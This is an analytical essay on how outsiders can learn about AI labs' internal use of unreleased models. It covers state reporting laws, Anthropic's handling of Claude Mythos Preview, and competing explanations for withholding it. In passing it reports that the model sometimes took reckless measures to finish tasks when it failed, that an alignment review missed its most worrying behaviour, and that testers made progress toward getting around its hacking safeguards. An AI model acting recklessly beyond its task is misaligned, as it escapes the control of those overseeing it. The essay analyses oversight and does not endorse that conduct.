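Buck Shlegeris, who had talked Connor Leahy out of publishing his copy of GPT-2, has estimated how much more insiders know than well-connected outsiders. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, he guesses that the information he would get from working at a leading AI company would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers. He is not very sure of the figure, which covers everything insiders learn, including how companies train their models to be safe.

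For individual models, the gap has varied a lot.

| Model | What insiders had | How long before the public could use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | A pretrained model | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | An early version of its first reasoning model | About 10 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos | A model in internal use from February 24, 2026 | 3.5 months, until Claude Fable 5 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | A model in heavy internal use by July 2026 | No release planned |

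The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a model that has only finished pretraining is not yet ready to use. Shlegeris thought competition was forcing companies to release their models sooner, but he expected this to reverse if one company pulled well ahead, perhaps because its AI was speeding up its research. That company would then be under less pressure to release anything.

That company would also have a commercial reason to keep its best model to itself. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with exclusive access to a system that speeds up research has a strong incentive to guard it. A long gap between internal use and release may therefore indicate a large lead, and outsiders should be slow to interpret it as caution.

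Withholding the model may not even be cautious. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models lets AI progress faster than society can understand and respond to it, and concentrates the most powerful systems in a few hands. The gap also deprives outside safety researchers of better models to study and use in their work. A company that accepted this argument might release a model it was worried about if it was going to use the model internally anyway.

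### How outsiders learn of unreleased models

Companies sometimes show what an unreleased model can do. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed on September 8, 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, that a more powerful model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Mills adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

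Such a proof shows a competitor that its rival has a strong model, but not whether the model passed its safety tests or whether the rival also uses it to build the next one.

Insiders may also run these models on a larger scale than most customers could. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model processed 31 million tokens, or pieces of words, in about 36 hours. That is roughly ten times what a subscriber on a $200-a-month plan could get in the same time. But the run would have cost only about $1,250 at the list price of the best public models, so a business could easily afford a run of this size, though it couldn't buy access to the unreleased model.

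### What companies must report

California was the first US state to make companies report on internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California State Assembly committee described the bill's definition of catastrophic risk as covering a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, so it includes the danger of theft that METR described.

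Competitors learn almost nothing from these summaries. Companies submit them confidentially, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. From 2027 the state must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but it will anonymize and combine the information. Even the state has to rely on the companies' own accounts. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 requires companies to submit summaries but not the underlying test data, and provides no independent way to verify the summaries.

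Kwon and Casper found similar gaps elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also covers internal use, but like SB 53 it leaves important terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but developers owe regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. A bill in the US Congress would have let regulators request code and weights, but regulators could have enforced the bill only once a company released its system.

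Anthropic's policy goes further than these laws by promising public reports. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must later explain how it decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, so they could notice if the public version were misleading.

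### The dispute over Mythos

The 30-day rule first appeared in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic made Mythos available to its own staff the same day. It published its analysis of the model's alignment risks on April 7, 42 days later, when it announced Mythos to the public.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, asks whether that was too late. If Anthropic had determined on the first day that Mythos posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, it would have had to publish by March 25. If it had determined this by March 8, it would have had to publish before April 7. But the policy set no deadline for that determination, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the decision was Anthropic's to make.

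Anthropic's analysis put the overall alignment risk from Mythos at "very low, but higher than for previous models." That is probably a significant additional risk if "significant" refers to the size of the increase, but probably not if it refers to the absolute level of risk. The post's author considers this part of the case unclear.

The author thinks Anthropic more likely broke a different rule, which required it to publish its analysis when it "publicly" deployed a much more capable model. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before April 7. A commenter on the same post objects that a deployment is public only if ordinary people can use the model, and they couldn't use Mythos. Others reply that Anthropic itself cited this rule when it published the analysis, even though Mythos was still available only to selected organizations. If giving access to about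 40 more organizations counted as public deployment, giving it to the first partners probably did too.

On the evidence in the post, Anthropic was probably late under the rule on public deployment but can defend itself under the rule on internal use. That defense shows how weak the internal rule is. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, but under the July version the 30 days still start only when the company makes its determination.

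Anthropic also applied some restraint inside the company. It introduced a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wider use of Mythos as an agent among its staff, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The review found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. But it missed the most worrying behavior, according to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic later acknowledged that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first chose to use Mythos internally.

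Anthropic then gave Mythos more freedom than earlier models. A passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says that the company had come to use it "quite broadly," often with less human interaction, because it seemed exceptionally reliable. It also says that on the rare occasions when Mythos failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task. A competitor that knew all this in March could have inferred that Anthropic considered internal use safe enough, but should not have assumed that Anthropic had already found out how safe it was.

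### Why outsiders mostly see release decisions

When a company releases a model, users report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. If an expected release doesn't happen, people notice that too. Kwon and Casper explain that internal use produces none of this, so outsiders know only what the company or a leaker tells them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies must submit detailed plans to a regulator before they start a trial.

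Internal models also change more often. A company that sells a model has to keep each version fairly stable for its customers, but it can retrain an internal one or connect it to new tools at any time. A risk assessment of an internal model can therefore be out of date within weeks.

Silence about internal use is therefore hard to interpret. In the example with three equally likely reasons for withholding a model, suppose that a company that restricts internal use announces it only half the time. If the outsider hears nothing, the chance that the rival feared loss of control falls from 33% to 27%. It would fall to 18% if the outsider knew that the rival was using the model freely inside the company.

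Outsiders knew about Anthropic's 14-day wait only because Anthropic announced it, and they would need someone like an embedded evaluator to confirm that Anthropic was keeping to it. If another lab waited 60 days because it was alarmed by its model, but didn't announce the wait, a competitor deciding whether to use a similar model internally might never find out. The competitor would see only whether the lab had released the model, a decision that depends much more on what customers might do with it.

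## The withholding of Claude Mythos Preview, tested against each explanation

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. It said the model was too good at hacking. Sceptics offered other reasons: Anthropic didn't have enough chips to run the model for everyone, or it wanted to stop competitors from copying the model, get publicity, or mend its relations with the US government. These explanations imply different things about what Anthropic would do next and what outsiders would find when they tested the model, so the events of the following eight months help us compare them.

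### What Anthropic did in April

Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

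According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

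Anthropic wrote in the system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks, that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. It judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk of someone creating a new kind of biological or chemical weapon would stay low even after a general release. So by its own account, Anthropic withheld the model only because of the danger that people would misuse it for hacking.

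In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's more general caution about GPT-2 with Anthropic's specific fear that anyone with a credit card could use Mythos to attack essentially all the world's software.

Two of the launch partners, Google and Microsoft, also compete with Anthropic. They could see what the model did to their own code, whereas OpenAI, which wasn't a partner, had to rely on what Anthropic and others published.

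Anthropic didn't fully control who used the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and then used the model regularly.

### What outsiders found when they tested it

If Anthropic was telling the truth about the danger, outside testers should have found Mythos Preview much better at hacking than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute ran some of the first tests. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, says that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

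AISI also had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the task, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the network had no defenders, and the test didn't penalize actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

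In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together, finding a flaw and building an exploit (a working method of using the flaw in an attack). Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

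Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been launched without causing a disaster. Epoch AI found two problems with the comparison. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and on some tests both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. On the combined measure, GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend.

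The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 large organizations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April, and 262% more in May, than in a typical period of 2025. By June 2, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But they had also searched much harder than before, with up to $100 million of free use of the model. If a company spends three times as much looking for flaws and finds three times as many, its new tool may be no better than its old one.

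The partners' reports vary. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with several AI tools. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

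This doesn't make the model much less dangerous. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, their weakness at exploiting them helped protect the public, and exploiting flaws is where Mythos Preview improved most. Epoch AI concludes that wide access to such abilities would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

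### The release of Claude Fable 5

Nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners, and that the partners would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. So Anthropic gave the public a model about as capable as the one it had withheld, or slightly more so.

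The main difference was the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over requests about hacking, can't reason well enough to carry out the high-risk ones. In Anthropic's tests the safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to get around them. In a separate program, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying and found no general way around them, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

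We would expect this from a company worried about hacking. Anthropic released the model once it thought it could block its use for hacking, and kept the version without those blocks for vetted defenders. In October it was still vetting defenders, through a program with three levels of access.

The speed of the change is harder to explain. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic would release Fable 5 at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic says it had spent those weeks improving the safeguards and had deliberately made them too strict, so they sometimes blocked harmless requests. But it also said it wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly," and competition may have influenced how soon it considered the safeguards good enough.

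In April, Anthropic used narrow filters against requests related to biological weapons. By June it was no longer certain that these were enough, so it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. A competitor that had taken the April system card as reassurance about biology would have needed to revise that judgment.

### Whether Anthropic lacked the computing power

Lee (2026) wrote in May, in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, that suspicion of a chip shortage had grown as people noticed how unreliable Anthropic's services had become. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* had explained in April that a chip running Mythos can't run another model at the same time, and that Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing customers. Offering Mythos to subscribers, who pay a flat fee however much they use, would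 have made this much worse.

Some US officials also thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. "Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). This denial is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic had a reason not to admit to a shortage. Soon after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI told its investors that its greater computing power gave it an advantage over Anthropic.

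The price is another clue. A commenter on *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* noted that Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and thought this might be because it was expensive to run on unsuitable hardware. The commenter expected the cost to fall to about twice that of Opus by the end of 2026, as better chips arrived. In June, Anthropic charged 60% less for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 than it had for Mythos Preview, which is already twice the Opus price by the commenter's figures. Either such models had become much cheaper to run by then, or the earlier price had included a large profit.

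Capacity certainly affected how Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions only until June 22, then charge extra for it until there was enough capacity to include it again. This shows that a company can respond to a shortage without withholding a model. In April, Anthropic could have left Mythos Preview out of its subscriptions and sold it to anyone willing to pay $125 per million tokens, raising the price if demand exceeded capacity.

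A shortage of computing power also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose customers who maintain critical software, or why it later blocked requests about hacking. All of Fable 5's filters together affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and a different model answered those requests, so the filters saved hardly any computing power.

But a shortage would have made withholding the model cheaper. Suppose the chips needed for a public release of Mythos Preview would have earned $500 million from that release, but earned $400 million running Opus. Withholding the model would then have cost Anthropic $100 million, before counting any goodwill, and its restraint would imply less worry than if it had given up the full $500 million. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially, which would be true with or without a shortage.

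### Whether Anthropic was protecting its product

Another theory is that Anthropic wanted to keep its best model away from companies that might copy it. David Crawshaw, who runs the start-up exe.dev, called the safety explanation "marketing cover" in a post quoted in AIChief's *Anthropic's Mythos*. He thought the best models would now be available only to large businesses, so that smaller labs couldn't distill them. He predicted that by the time ordinary people could use Mythos, there would be a newer model that only businesses could buy.

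Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with it. Stratechery argued that stopping such copying would help Anthropic keep its prices high and reduce competition for scarce chips.

Crawshaw's prediction failed in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners on the same day and at the same price, and said the two performed effectively the same in more than 95% of sessions. A company trying to create a premium product for businesses would have reserved what most businesses pay for, such as better programming, whereas Anthropic reserved the ability to hack and, for some researchers, the ability to answer questions about biology.

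Anthropic was still trying to hinder competitors. Fable 5 had a filter against distillation and a safeguard, hidden at first, that made it less useful to anyone building an advanced language model. The Stimson Center described this safeguard as a measure against distillation, but the system card passage quoted in Stratechery says users would be told about distillation and not about the limits on building models. Anthropic expected those limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended them as a way to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. After criticism, it agreed to tell users when the limits applied.

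So a wish to prevent copying could have contributed to the April decision, when Anthropic had not yet launched these filters. But it explains the whole decision poorly, because Fable 5 exposed the same abilities to copying two months later. This explanation would be more plausible if Anthropic used its November pause on general releases to sell newer models to large companies while the public waited.

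### Whether the warning was an advertisement

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing," though he conceded that some of the concern was real. Stratechery compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but noted that the wolf does come at the end of the story.

The model did not disappoint outside testers, and the restrictions outlasted the news coverage. Both would have been unlikely if Anthropic had mainly wanted attention. Anthropic may have exaggerated how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, but its claims about exploits were correct.

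The restrictions also kept annoying customers long after they stopped being news. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. Anthropic revised the safeguards in September. A company that only wanted to look careful could have relaxed them in June, before they drove anyone away.

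The tests don't show that Anthropic was indifferent to the publicity, because an accurate warning can also be a good advertisement. By June, Stratechery accepted that the cautious release may have been justified. It argued instead that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety reasons, but that the policies it adopts for those reasons keep turning out to be good for its business. If that is right, a competitor won't learn much by asking whether Anthropic is sincere. It would learn more from decisions in which safety and profit conflicted, such as keeping filters that customers disliked.

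### Whether Anthropic wanted to please the government

Anthropic was already disputing the supply-chain-risk label with the Pentagon when it announced Mythos Preview. A model that could break into every major operating system gave the government a strong reason to end the dispute. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials. Three weeks later, Axios reported that the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use Mythos.

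The government then helped decide who else could use the model. According to The Decoder, the White House, worried about security and computing power, rejected Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organizations that already had access. In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organizations.

A competitor that took the small number of users in May as a measure of Anthropic's own worry would have been misled, because Anthropic wanted to include more than twice as many organizations as the White House allowed.

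Government relations explain the original decision less well. Anthropic could have given officials early access and still sold the model to everyone else. If the aim was to please the White House, the decision also failed. The government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 three days after its release, reportedly following a warning from Amazon's chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*).

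### What OpenAI and Google did with their own models

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 that spring although it was also good at hacking. This is some evidence that OpenAI thought Anthropic was too cautious, and the lack of a disaster afterwards is some evidence that OpenAI was right about GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, so launching it was not equivalent to releasing Mythos Preview.

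OpenAI's later conduct was closer to Anthropic's. It limited GPT-5.6 in June mostly because the government asked it to, so that decision is little evidence of how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was. But in August it slowed the release of Astra because of what the model might do in a cyberattack, a reason Altman had partly dismissed as marketing in April. OpenAI's decision wasn't fully independent of Anthropic's, because by August any American lab releasing a strong hacking model had to consider how the government would react. But OpenAI had tested its own model and was not relying on Anthropic's word.

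Google's case is less informative. The company had used Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner. Its limited release of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July resembles Anthropic's treatment of Mythos, but the delay to its flagship model that summer was not a sign of caution.

### What a rival could infer in April and in December

Several of these motives probably operated together. The main motive is the one without which Anthropic would have released the model in April. Suppose an outsider first considered all five equally likely to be the main one. The table shows how two later events should have changed that opinion, based on rough guesses of how likely each event was under each explanation.

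| Main reason for withholding | Probability on April 7 | Chance that testers would find a real jump in hacking ability | Chance of a June release like Fable 5's | Probability in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from hacking | 20% | 90% | 50% | 63% |
| Too little computing power | 20% | 50% | 20% | 14% |
| Publicity | 20% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Protecting the product | 20% | 50% | 10% | 7% |
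| Relations with the government | 20% | 50% | 10% | 7% |

The result depends partly on where the outsider started. Someone who was 60% sure in April that the withholding was all publicity, and gave each of the other explanations 10%, would put danger at 45% and publicity at 36% by December.

Suppose a competitor had a comparable model and was 75% confident, from its own tests, that releasing it without special safeguards would be good. If we keep the assumptions of the five-lab example and treat the other four motives as uninformative, Anthropic's restraint should have lowered that confidence to 71% in April and 61% by December. Neither drop is large, because the evidence is only one rival's decision.

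A competitor could learn much more from what Anthropic published than from its decision to withhold the model. Even in April, Anthropic had described specific flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux that the software's maintainers had already fixed, so experts could check them. A competitor could give its own model similar tasks and see whether it performed as well. If it did, the competitor would have direct evidence of the danger and much less need to guess at Anthropic's motives.

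By December the competitor also knew that Anthropic was willing to release such a model with safeguards. For a company planning to do the same, the April decision was no longer much of a reason to wait if its safeguards were about as good. The decision was still a reason not to publish the weights of a model with these abilities. Fable 5's filters are separate systems that Anthropic runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloaded a similar model could run it without such filters.
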